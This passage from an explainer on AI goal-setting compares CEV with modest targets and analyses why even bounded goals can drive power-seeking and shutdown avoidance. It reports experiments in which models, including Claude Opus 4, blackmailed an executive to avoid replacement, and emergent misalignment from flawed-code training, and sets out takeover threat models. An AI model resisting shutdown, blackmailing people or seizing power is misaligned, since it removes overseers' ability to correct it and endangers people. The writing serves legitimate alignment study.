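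If the builders tried to repair this by allowing only Pareto improvements, changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off, the AI would have no permitted option, because with billions of people, every possible action will make things worse for someone, and so will doing nothing. If they dropped the random vote instead, a bare majority could again do whatever it likes.

Cederborg thinks a safe AI has to give each person real influence over which preferences about that person it adopts, and that no AI that simply serves a group can do this. He imagines Dave, who cracks his knuckles and likes being someone who does. Everyone else wants the AI to change him, and nobody values autonomy for its own sake. An AI that does what the group wants has to change Dave, while one that gives him a say over preferences about himself has to leave him alone.

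This is right as a point about the concept, but it doesn't show that CEV would mistreat real people, many of whom care a great deal about autonomy and would probably still care after reflection. Still, Dave's safety would depend on what everyone else turned out to want. Yudkowsky admitted in 2004 that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would add a bill of rights, but he wouldn't write one into the starting procedure because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

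Arbital later offered a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, and use them to accept or reject the plan for everyone. If the plan was rejected, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the new plan failed the same test, the AI would shut down. This might well prevent a disaster, but outsiders would have to hope that the contributors were decent.

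Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore a preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. That removes the fanatics' threat, as long as people can agree on which preferences are about Steve. A neighbour's wish for quiet evenings is about noise, but it is also about whether Steve plays his drums. Some fanatics sincerely believe that punishing heretics is good for the heretics, so "concern for his well-being" would need a careful definition too.

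### A scale for comparing targets

Smaller targets give up different things. A scale that Nate Soares published in 2022 helps compare them. It ranks futures by how much of the reachable universe's potential they realize, roughly as follows.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than 95%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilizations |
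| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

CEV aims for the top row. The scale ranks modest plans low because it compares each outcome with what the whole reachable universe could hold. A billion years of peace and prosperity on Earth, with the rest of the universe left empty, would rank below Pretty Good, although most people alive today would call it a triumph. The scale also doesn't measure how likely a target is to work. A botched CEV that gave power to fanatics could land in the bottom row, well below the universe full of paperclips that people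 usually cite as the disaster to avoid.

### Doing what is morally permissible

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right. He worries that this could demand too much of us. If morality requires maximizing pleasure, the AI might turn everyone alive into matter that produces pleasure more efficiently. Under his weaker alternative, moral permissibility, the AI would choose, among the morally permissible actions, one that humanity's CEV would prefer, and it would shut down if the instruction had no definite meaning.

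Bostrom also points out that a compromise with such a demanding morality might sacrifice very little. If humans kept the Milky Way for themselves, about a hundred billion other galaxies could still be devoted to pleasure. To somebody who cares only about pleasure, that future would be about a hundred-billionth less valuable than one that devoted every galaxy to it, and would still easily count as a Strong Utopia.

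Moral permissibility is a less demanding standard for an AI than moral perfection, but it is hardly simpler to specify than CEV, because it includes CEV and adds a test of which actions are allowed. The test also requires moral facts that an AI could discover, and many philosophers doubt that such facts exist. It would give some protection against Cederborg's fanatics, because if torturing heretics is impermissible, no amount of bargaining can make it an option.

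### Large gains for everyone

The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed aiming for a "Paretotopian" outcome, in which every party gains a great deal. This goal doesn't require agreement about morality, and it applies to the governments and companies that control AI as much as to the AI itself. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argued that if people suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, cooperating would be a safer way to get richer than fighting. Drexler (2024) returned to the idea in an essay with the same title.

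Suppose that two rivals have one unit of resources each, and that technology raises the total to 2,000. An even split gives each of them 1,000. One rival could try to seize 1,800, but would be left with its original unit if it failed. If each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it, the even split is worth about 10 doublings and a successful grab about 10.8, so the grab makes sense only if its chance of success is above 92%. Although growth leaves far more resources to fight over, it makes the extra share a poor reason to risk everything. Drexler's essay adds that a grab provokes opposition while a plan that looks fair attracts support, and that some desires can be fully satisfied.

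The result depends on those diminishing returns. A rival that values every unit equally, perhaps because it wants as many happy people or temples as possible, would gamble on a 56% chance. The commenter who listed the rival voting schemes makes the related point that, under CEV, abundance can settle conflicts between people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what the world as a whole is like, and satisfying those wishes takes resources that others could use.

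Cederborg's objection to Pareto improvements applies only to a strict reading of the Paretotopian goal. An AI forbidden to make any person worse off by their own standards could never act, because some people would hate to see their enemies prosper. Drexler's argument requires only large gains for the parties that could otherwise start a conflict. This weaker requirement is easier to meet, but it doesn't protect people too weak to threaten anyone. The outcome's position on Soares's scale would depend on what the parties did with their new wealth.

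### A utopia for each person

Private utopias avoid more of these disputes. Yampolskiy (2019) separates learning each person's values from combining the values of many people, and proposes giving each person their own universe so that the AI has little combining to do. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) suggests individual utopias based on people's extrapolated volitions. A commenter on that proposal expects people to prefer virtual worlds, which the laws of physics wouldn't constrain, and thinks the AI could simply give everyone an equal share of computing power.

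Much of what people value involves other people, though, and a friend may not want to live in your utopia. An AI could create companions who do, but if they are conscious, somebody has to represent their interests. One terrible rule Yudkowsky described in 2004 would let people do anything with their own computing power, including create innocent beings and torture them. A selfish majority might vote for it, since they would lose nothing by it. So private utopias need common rules, at least against torture and attacks on one another, and somebody has to choose those rules on everyone's behalf.

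Yudkowsky had another reason not to start with individual wishes. A collective procedure can decide to give everybody a private world, but once each person controls only their own world, nobody can change the arrangement between the worlds, so the programmers would have to get it right the first time. They would also have to decide what to do about babies. A six-month-old doesn't want to become a human adult, and an AI that extrapolated the baby's wishes in isolation might turn the baby into something very strange. Yudkowsky thought most people would want to prevent that, though he admitted future people might disagree.

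A universe of private worlds could reach Weak Utopia if the common rules were good, and perhaps higher if variety and self-direction are most of what matters. But it could be a dystopia, even with every owner delighted, if the rules let some owners fill their worlds with victims.

### Ruling out only catastrophe

The least ambitious target is a floor, meaning that the AI prevents a short list of disasters, such as human extinction, permanent tyranny and torture on a vast scale, and leaves everything else to people. The AI Nanny, a proposed guardian with limited aims, is one version. A floor requires no theory of the good life and no rule for combining billions of people's wishes. It also fits Yudkowsky's idea that people need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

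The list still has to be right. If it mentions only extinction, the AI could allow a future in which everyone survives in misery, which most people would consider worse than an empty universe. "Permanent tyranny" is harder to define than extinction, and a group that expects to lose power will be tempted to call its rivals tyrants. The AI would also need enough power to stop anyone about to cause one of these catastrophes.

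On Soares's scale, a good floor removes the dystopias but doesn't determine which of the other outcomes people get. Humanity might use its safety to build a Strong Utopia or settle for a mediocre future indefinitely. Some proposals also set a standard or a direction. A common-sense utopia would guarantee a life that is good by ordinary standards, while *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* recommends viatopia, an intermediate state from which people could reach an excellent future. An AI that only follows instructions has no fixed place on the scale, since the outcome depends on who gives the instructions and what they ask for.

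## Whether a modest goal is easier to specify

Any goal for an AI, from CEV down to a short list of forbidden disasters, needs some description of what counts as success. Premise 2 of the case for a modest goal is that such a goal is easier to describe and to instil. The main argument that it is easier to describe is that more futures satisfy it, so it takes less information to pick one out. An AI that aims for the best possible future has to rank excellent futures against one another, so its goal has to specify whether more art and less adventure would be an improvement. An AI that aims for an acceptable future can count either as a success. To use invented figures, suppose that one possible future in a trillion is acceptable and one in a trillion trillion is close to the best. Narrowing all futures down to an acceptable one then takes about 40 yes-or-no answers, and narrowing them down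 to a near-best one takes about 80.

A modest goal also doesn't have to specify the exact boundary of what is acceptable. Someone who wants to stay in France can stay within 100 kilometres of Bourges without knowing where the border is. This rules out Paris, but that doesn't matter if any part of France is fine. Similarly, builders could choose a plain, familiar kind of good life and leave out many stranger ones that might be just as good, so they wouldn't have to decide the hard cases.

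The target "within 100 kilometres of Bourges" also includes spots one kilometre underground. Nobody needs to mention altitude to a human traveller, but an AI that optimizes hard may push whatever its goal omits to an extreme, as the theorem on omitted attributes illustrates. The future also has many more dimensions than a map. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that lowering the standard helps much, and he thinks there may be no simple handwritten goal that would achieve even 20% of the future's potential value.

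He supports this partly with a counting argument. Most long strings of data have no much shorter description, and fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be described in 990 bytes or less. He therefore expects attempts to reduce all of value to one principle to fail, as he thinks Bentham's reduction to pleasure did. This is weak evidence by itself because human values aren't a random string. Evolution and culture produced them and may have left considerable regularity. A modest goal also needs only a description that reliably avoids disaster. That may be much shorter than a description of everything good, and the best way to find out is to try writing one.

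### Two strawberries on a plate

In a 2018 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, Yudkowsky proposed a task that seems to have nothing to do with ethics. An AI must make two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level but not the molecular level, and put them on a plate without destroying the world. He chose it because the AI would have to invent sophisticated biotechnology. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), adds that the AI must then do nothing else, and explains what each part tests. Copying the cells requires a capable AI. If it makes strawberries rather than something else, its builders know how to direct it. If it then stops, it is either corrigible or very good at understanding what people mean by inaction.

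Describing the strawberries is the easy part. *Identify goal concept*, another Arbital entry, covers how to convey that a person wants a real strawberry, not a plastic one that looks right on a webcam. A few good examples might be enough for that. The entry treats finding all the harmful effects people could care about as a separate, larger problem.

Yudkowsky gives examples of such effects. The AI might build further superintelligences to help it, prevent anyone from shutting it down, or surround the strawberries with giant fortresses to bring the probability of success as close as possible to 1. Other unwanted effects are easy to think of, such as the AI letting its engineered cells escape into the wild or hiring laboratory staff under false pretences.

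The three words "do nothing else" can't replace the whole list, because the AI can't obey them literally. It has to get atoms from somewhere, and computers give off heat. It has to know which changes matter, and that depends on what people care about. Moving a cubic metre of soil is trivial unless the soil comes from a grave. Inaction can be objectionable too. Nearly two people die every second, and an AI that had just reinvented cell biology could presumably save some of them. If it cared about people, it would find it hard to stop once the strawberries were on the plate. A thoroughly benevolent AI might therefore fail the strawberry test, so it is an odd model for the AI that builders want.

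One way to avoid writing the list would be to limit what the AI thinks about. An AI that reasoned only about the contents of a sealed box would make no plans about its operators or its off switch. But it could still harm the world outside, since advanced machinery in a small box could release enough heat to wreck everything nearby. Nobody knows how to limit what a network thinks about, either. Penalties for side effects are a more developed approach, but they also have difficulties.

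Narrow tasks do have one advantage. The rest of the world already exists, so the instruction "leave it roughly as it would have been" gives the AI a default. This instruction is imprecise, but it covers many things that nobody then has to list.

Yudkowsky, however, says that getting the strawberries onto the plate without destroying the universe is already 90% of the work of alignment, if not 99%, because most of the difficulty lies in getting an advanced AI to pursue any chosen goal. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but humans ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit desire to pass on their genes. He expects current training methods to fail in a similar way, whatever goal the developers choose.

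If he is right, replacing a grand goal with a small one saves at most a tenth of the work. Soares agrees that aiming an AI at all is harder than deciding where to aim it, but still considers CEV prohibitively difficult for a first AGI and recommends a simple, limited goal. The two views are compatible, because a tenth of an enormous job may be more than a hurried team can manage and may contain more than a tenth of the risk.

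In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for success. He would accept an AGI that completed one great feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current techniques aren't on course to achieve even that. His claim is about instilling goals in an AI, so it doesn't refute the idea that small goals are easier to describe.

### Keep everyone alive and comfortable

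A modest utopia can't rely on the strawberry-maker's default of leaving the world alone, because the AI's job is to look after the world. Suppose the builders start with "keep everyone alive and comfortable", and a tester looks for bad futures that fit the description, much as in Yudkowsky's exchange about happiness. Each time the tester finds one, the builders add a clause.

| A future that still fits | The clause to add | What the builders then have to decide |
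|---|---|---|
| Everyone lies sedated in a hospital bed | People are awake and active | How much activity a life needs, and whether a hermit has enough |
| An electrode keeps everyone content | Comfort comes from people's actual lives | Which changes of mood are acceptable, since many people take antidepressants |
| Everyone lives in a simulation with imaginary friends | Relationships are real | Whether an artificial companion can be a friend |
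| The AI bans sailing and mountaineering | People may take risks | Which risks, and who decides for children |
| A dying patient can never refuse treatment | People may choose to die | When such a choice is sound |
| Nobody has children, because every child might one day suffer | People may start families | What to do if the world becomes crowded |
| The AI talks everyone into wanting very little | The AI doesn't manipulate people | Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins |

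The clauses in the last column require the judgments about value that the builders hoped to avoid. Activity, truth, friendship and freedom are all on Frankena's list. The clauses also conflict. Letting people climb mountains means letting some of them die, so the AI needs some way to weigh freedom against survival.

A supporter of modest goals can reply that rough answers are good enough. For example, it might be fine to allow whatever risks were legal in Denmark in 2025. An AI that hardly ever tries to persuade anyone also doesn't have to find the exact line between persuasion and manipulation. This is a good reply wherever a wide range of answers would be acceptable, which is probably true of most of the questions in the table.

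It doesn't help with loopholes that nobody has thought of, though. A tester who has found seven can't tell how many remain, and a more capable AI will also consider futures that the tester would never imagine. The table shows that the first short description of a modest utopia is inadequate, but not how long an adequate one would be.

### Naming a procedure instead of a list

Writing out the clauses is direct specification, in which the builders state the content of the goal themselves. In indirect specification, they name a procedure for finding the content. "The text of the first edition of *Middlemarch*" identifies roughly 300,000 words in eight. CEV similarly tells the AI how to find out what people would want, so its description could be shorter than that of a handwritten modest utopia. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim about complexity, because he denies only that there is a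 "simple and non-meta solution". Soares thinks that writing down the nature of goodness by hand is doomed, but this doesn't worry him because people can specify a process for working out what humans value.

The eight words are useful only to somebody who can get the book. Arbital makes a similar point about telling an AI to compute what is "right", because the builders have to supply a question that the AI can compute. Even some computable questions are unusable. Yudkowsky imagines a program that finds human value by re-running evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one turns out roughly like humanity. The program would be very short, but it would need an absurd amount of computing power and do terrible things to the species it discarded.

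Some alignment researchers suspect that a CEV-like goal might be easier to define than the strawberry task. "What this agent wants" may have a compact mathematical definition that works for any agent, whereas the strawberry task's requirement of "no undesirable side effects" covers a long list of outcomes to avoid. Critics answer that people don't have tidy utility functions. They add that developers can safely collect evidence about human wishes only with weak systems, and that this evidence must then hold for much stronger ones. The critics have the better case for now, because nobody has used such a definition to work out what any real person wants.

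Comparing an indirect version of CEV with a handwritten modest utopia is unfair, because builders could specify a modest utopia indirectly too, perhaps as "a future that nearly everyone alive today would find acceptable if they understood it". The AI would then need only a yes or no from each person, not a ranking of all the futures they would accept. These answers would also be easier to combine, because people who prefer very different futures can accept the same one. So if both goals are indirect, the modest one is easier to specify.

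How much easier a modest goal is to specify depends on what "if they understood it" requires. An AI that searches hard for futures people would approve may find some that look wonderful but are actually bad, which Stuart Armstrong calls siren worlds. To rule them out, the builders must specify what it means to be well informed and not manipulated, which is already a substantial part of CEV.

### What language models already know

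Programmers no longer have to think of every clause in the table themselves. A current language model can explain why a world of sedated people in hospital beds isn't what anyone meant by comfort. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett considered whether Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should now think value alignment easier than they once did, given how well GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits. He argued that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than expected, since developers could get a decent approximation of human judgement by questioning a model. He wasn't claiming that the three had believed AIs would fail to understand those values.

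The usual reply is that an AI can understand human values without caring about them, just as a con artist may understand exactly what his victim values. Soares made this point before GPT-4 appeared, writing that a language model's skill with moral questions is little evidence either way about how hard alignment is. Similarly, chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that is no reason to think that chimpanzees, if made far more intelligent and taught about evolution, would be more likely than squirrels to give up their hunger and eat only for the sake of their genes.

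This is a good reply about instilling a goal, but Barnett's argument is about specifying one, and he accepts that the two differ. A more direct objection is that "do whatever the model rates highly" is a proxy, so a powerful optimizer may find the few bizarre futures that the model misjudges.

Experiments from 2025 support the distinction between knowing and caring. In *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email, where the models learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Some models noted in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead, so they hardly lacked the moral concept. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the 96% rate is weak evidence about ordinary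 use.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, such as claiming that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training examples included the explanation that the flawed code was for a computer security class. Training on flawed code seems to have changed the model's behaviour well beyond code, which is easier to explain if the network already grouped many kinds of bad behaviour together. That is a point in Barnett's favour, but the result also gives reason to doubt that the good behaviour was firmly in place.

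It is unclear how well such concepts would hold up in a far more capable AI. Soares expects an AI's abilities to extend well beyond the situations it trained on, and its good behaviour to fail there. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards the ones people intended. Though mostly pessimistic, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. One reason for hope is that judging a result is often easier than producing it, so a model might recognize a bad future without knowing how to bring it about.

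If Barnett is right, every target becomes easier to specify, but the gain is probably largest for a modest utopia. This is because people have written a great deal about whether people are safe, lonely or free, while there are no reports of what humanity wants after thousands of years of reflection. Language models therefore strengthen premise 2 as a claim about describing the goal, but they also make describing it a smaller part of the whole problem.

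### When a near miss is worse than a wide one

A goal that is easier to specify gives builders a better chance of success, but they also have to consider what happens if they fail. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* that an AI that is nearly right about human values could be worse than one that is completely wrong. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to fill the universe with people, but an AI with slightly distorted human values might fill it with people whose lives are dreadful. It might understand that people don't want to die but not what they want to live for, and keep them alive forever in darkness and silence. Or it might learn that people think some hardship gives life meaning, and impose far too much.

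If Tomasik is right, progress in alignment could increase the danger of extreme suffering before reducing it. How much this matters depends on the odds. If a universe of paperclips is worth nothing and a hellish near miss is 100 times as bad as success is good, attempting the richer goal is better than a guaranteed universe of paperclips only if success is more than 100 times as likely as the hellish near miss.

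Arbital's entry on hyperexistential separation similarly recommends keeping an AI's design far from any design that would produce a hyperexistential catastrophe, an outcome worse than extinction. If an AI contains an accurate measure of everything people value, a single misplaced minus sign could make it pursue the worst possible world. With the same fault, an AI that measured only strawberries would just try to keep strawberries off the plate.

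This kind of error has happened on a small scale. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people would like, and a bug reversed the sign of its reward. The human raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished.

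A reversed goal would be obvious enough to catch easily in testing, and designers can also guard against it. They could define a harmless event, such as a particular meaningless inscription appearing, as the worst possible outcome. An AI with its goal reversed would then cover the universe in inscriptions instead of torturing people. This works only if the goal is exactly reversed, though, and most of Tomasik's near misses aren't reversals.

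Hellish near misses might also be rare. Hatred of suffering is a large part of what people value, so an AI that had learned most human values would probably have learned that one too. Simple goals also carry some risk of suffering. A paperclip maximizer might create suffering minds as workers, or simulate them while planning, a possibility that Tomasik himself takes seriously. Nobody has good estimates of any of these probabilities.

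The risk of near misses is a much better argument for narrow tasks than for modest utopias. "Keep everyone alive and comfortable" is as much about people as CEV is, and an AI that got only the first half nearly right could keep people alive forever in darkness. A handwritten goal may even be more vulnerable to near misses, because CEV at least takes into account whether people would object to the result.

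A narrow goal is not enough to keep human values out of an AI built from a language model. Whatever its task, the AI already has a detailed picture of what people love and dread, and Betley's experiment suggests that a little training in the wrong direction can have wide effects. Builders who wanted to keep human values out could train a strawberry-making AI on biology and exclude most other human writing. That AI would know very little about how to torment people, but it would also know very little about which side effects they would mind.

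## Why a bounded goal can still call for power

A small goal may be easier to describe than all of human value, but premise 3 is the separate claim that an AI with a small goal has less reason to seize power. This is partly right, because an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use another factory, while an AI that wants only a million has almost nothing left to gain after the millionth. But if the second AI is a maximizer and extra power has no downside for it, it will still choose that power for even a tiny expected gain.

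In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses an AI whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips that meet some specification. He points out that nothing in this goal gives the AI a reason to stop once it has made them. In their online supplement *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a superintelligence that cared only about painting one particular car red would find uses for more energy, such as making extra sure that the car is red and building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. These AIs have several different reasons to want power, and changing the goal to remove one reason may leave the others.

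### Raising the odds of success

Suppose the paperclip AI's ordinary plan has a 99.9% chance of producing the million. The factory might burn down, the wire might be faulty, or the operator might cancel the order. With a second factory, a much larger budget and nobody able to interrupt, the AI puts its chances at 99.999%. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, then:

EU(ordinary plan) = 0.99900

EU(plan with more power) = 0.99999

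The gain is 0.099 percentage points, and as with the pink car in its guarded garage, nothing in the goal counts against taking it. Neither the operator's loss of authority nor the cost of electricity lowers the score.

This argument assumes that acquiring power has no downside. If acquiring it lowers expected utility by more than 0.00099, the AI will keep to the ordinary plan. The loss might come from the goal itself, such as a small penalty for money spent, or from the risk that a failed attempt to gain power ruins a job that was nearly certain to succeed. An AI that values every paperclip equally would accept a much larger loss, because control of a planet might multiply its output by billions. So premise 3 is right about the size of this incentive, but a bounded goal doesn't reduce it to zero.

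An AI that seeks more certainty of filling an order would not necessarily try to take over right away. The easiest improvements are usually ordinary ones, such as a spare machine or a better supplier. But a maximizer with free access to further improvements would keep making them, and once the machines are reliable, one of the main remaining risks is that people might cancel the order.

### Checking the result

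Bostrom's AI can also doubt whether it has made a million paperclips. It counts them using cameras and memory, and a sensible agent never assigns exactly zero probability to an error in either. It therefore has a reason to make extra paperclips. If the goal is exactly a million, extras would overshoot it, so the AI keeps recounting instead, and perhaps builds more computers to work out how it could have miscounted.

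Checking is worth something only if the AI can act on what it finds. Suppose again that the chance of success is 99.9%, that an inspection catches 99% of failures, and that the AI can repair every failure it catches. The chance of success becomes

0.999 + 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.99999

which is the same gain as before. A second inspection of the same quality adds 0.0000099, provided it doesn't miss the same faults, and a third adds a hundredth of that. The total never reaches 1, so an AI that can inspect for free never finishes.

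A very small penalty for each inspection is enough to end the process. If the penalty is a millionth of a unit of utility, the AI carries out two inspections and stops. Similarly, someone with a train to catch might go back once to check that the front door is locked, then leave despite some remaining doubt because checking again isn't worth missing the train.

### Keeping the result

It matters a great deal whether the goal is for the car to become red or to stay red. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody repaints it. The probability that it is still red after T years is

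(1 − 0.0001)^T

or about 99% after a century, 37% after 10,000 years, and less than 0.005% after 100,000. If the AI wants the car to be red for that entire period, defences that reduce the yearly risk to one in a billion raise its chance of success from almost nothing to 99.99%. Power now brings the AI nearly everything it wants, so premise 3 fails even as a claim about the size of the incentive. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a single thing that an AI wants to protect until the end of time is enough. The AI would then prefer to spend the universe's resources on defences, in case distant aliens turn up millions of years from now.

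Humans are a more immediate concern. They could repaint the car or switch the AI off, and they might build a rival superintelligence with a different goal for the car. An AI could therefore regard them as a threat even if it had no use for anything they own.

A deadline can reduce an AI's reasons to seek power. If the goal is for the car to be red at noon on Friday, nothing the AI does afterward can affect whether it succeeds, so it has no reason to keep guarding and inspecting the car unless it doubts its clock. Before noon it still has a reason to improve its chances, but power that takes years to acquire is useless to it. A deadline suits a single task better than a modest utopia, because people want lasting safety, and an AI with that goal might have to defend a whole society against rivals.

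### One preference that is never satisfied

People want oxygen, but only up to a point. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface and then, having enough air, stop thinking about it. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the wish to make the world better, which most people would keep acting on for as long as they saw easy ways to do so. Someone with both preferences can't be satisfied overall, and the same would be true of an AI. Suppose its utility function is

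U = min(a, 1) + min(b, 1) + 0.001c

where a, b and c are the resources it devotes to three goals. One unit satisfies the first goal and one unit satisfies the second. Every unit after that goes to the third, although that goal counts for only a thousandth as much. Its low weight means that it comes last in the queue, but once the other two goals have what they need, nothing else competes for the surplus.

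They also argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them can't be satisfied. As an invented example, if an AI has 50 preferences and each has an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This is a problem for developers who try to train an AI to have a bounded goal. Even if they succeed, the AI may pick up other preferences during training that the limit on the intended goal doesn't cover.

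Careless wording can also add an insatiable part to a goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Curing cancer is a task that can be finished, but "as quickly as possible" can never be fully satisfied, because a cure a minute earlier would always be better.

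Some preferences that can never be fully satisfied soon give an AI little reason to seek more resources. If the third goal contributed 1 − e^(−c) to utility instead of 0.001c, more resources would always help, but after ten units less than 0.00005 would be left to gain. The AI would still take resources that required no sacrifice, but it would give up almost nothing to get them. An AI with the original function would give up as much for the millionth unit as for the first.

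An AI could harm people without being hostile to them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to people who destroy chimpanzee habitat because they want timber and land. Those people already have plenty of land, but they can keep it and still take more. Similarly, an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would start from Earth, and it might use up Earth's resources on the way if it didn't care about the inhabitants.

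### What "most goals" means in the theorems

The mechanisms above have to be checked goal by goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a general result. They model an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward R(s) for being in each state s. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much total reward as possible. They then define the power of a state as

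POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the most discounted reward that an agent starting from s can get, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently switched off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it is stuck in. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

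Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent could remain in at least two states other than shutdown, then avoiding shutdown is optimal for "most" reward functions. To see what "most" means, take any reward function and list every way of assigning the same rewards to different states. In each list,

(number of versions that favour avoiding shutdown) ≥ (number that favour shutdown)

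Suppose that a game of Pac-Man can end with a ghost killing the player, with a cherry or with an apple, and that these endings have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Being killed is the best ending in two of the six possible orders, and surviving is best in the other four, because the player survives in two of the three endings.

So "most goals" is a count of rearrangements, not a forecast of the goals that AIs will have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some rearrangements may be more likely than others. Optimal agents also don't always choose the more powerful position. In one of their examples with random rewards, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first has only a 1/3 chance of being optimal. Extra options help an agent on average across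 many goals, but an agent with one particular goal may have no use for them.

Under this definition, the theorem can hold for an easily satisfied goal even if the AI would usually be indifferent to its off switch. Suppose there are ten possible endings, one of which is shutdown, and the AI is equally satisfied with all but one of them. The bad ending could be any of the ten. If it is shutdown, the AI avoids shutdown. In the other nine cases, shutdown is as good as any other acceptable ending. The theorem holds because the AI favors avoiding shutdown in one case and favors shutdown in none. If only one ending satisfied the AI, it would avoid shutdown in nine cases and choose it in one. An undemanding goal can therefore weaken the tendency to avoid shutdown considerably without making the theorem false. This gives some support to premise 3, but only for goals that succeed even when the AI is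 off, unlike fetching coffee, which requires the machine to stay on until the coffee has arrived.

### Agents that settle for good enough

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, and a satisficer doesn't even try to be. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. Let θ be whatever sets the agent's target, such as a utility function, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in set A. A way of making decisions is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each θ that makes A more likely than B, there are n rearrangements of θ that make B more likely than A, with no rearrangement counted twice. They prove that, among the rearrangements of any θ,

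#{θ : p(B | θ) > p(A | θ)} ≥ n × #{θ : p(A | θ) > p(B | θ)}

where # means "the number of". If B contains the outcomes that require the agent to stay on, the agent will stay on for most targets in the rearrangement sense.

Satisficers meet the condition. In the Pac-Man case, a satisficer could choose at random among all endings with a reward of at least 3. It always survives when death has a reward of 0, which happens in two of the six orders. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two orders and equally likely in four.

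Averaged over the six orders, the satisficer survives two-thirds of the time, but so do a maximizer, an agent that picks an ending at random, and even an agent that tries to get the lowest possible reward. They tend to survive because more of the possible endings leave the agent alive than dead, not because of any desire for power in the satisficer, and a threshold doesn't change that. A threshold also doesn't rule out other dangers, such as a satisficer building a harder-working successor.

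Turner and Tadepalli argue that, in practice, useful AI systems have to be retargetable, because an agent that does the same thing whatever its instructions isn't much use. More capable systems tend to be easier to retarget. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms can't affect where it goes. An algorithm that explores better can fetch a sword if the reward for the sword is higher than the reward for the key. If the same is true of shutdown, the ease of switching off weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones, since weak systems may be unable to find the plans in which they stay on.

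Turner has since become much less confident that his original results matter in practice. In 2023 he added a note to an earlier post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought the post gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Developers use rewards to adjust a network during training, and the finished network need not have reward as its goal. He considered the treatment in his paper with Tadepalli more realistic, though that paper still relies on counting rearrangements.

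### Critics of the step from useful to pursued

Thorstad, a philosopher, separates three claims. The first is that power helps with a wide range of goals. The second is that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue it. The third is that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he thinks neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it.

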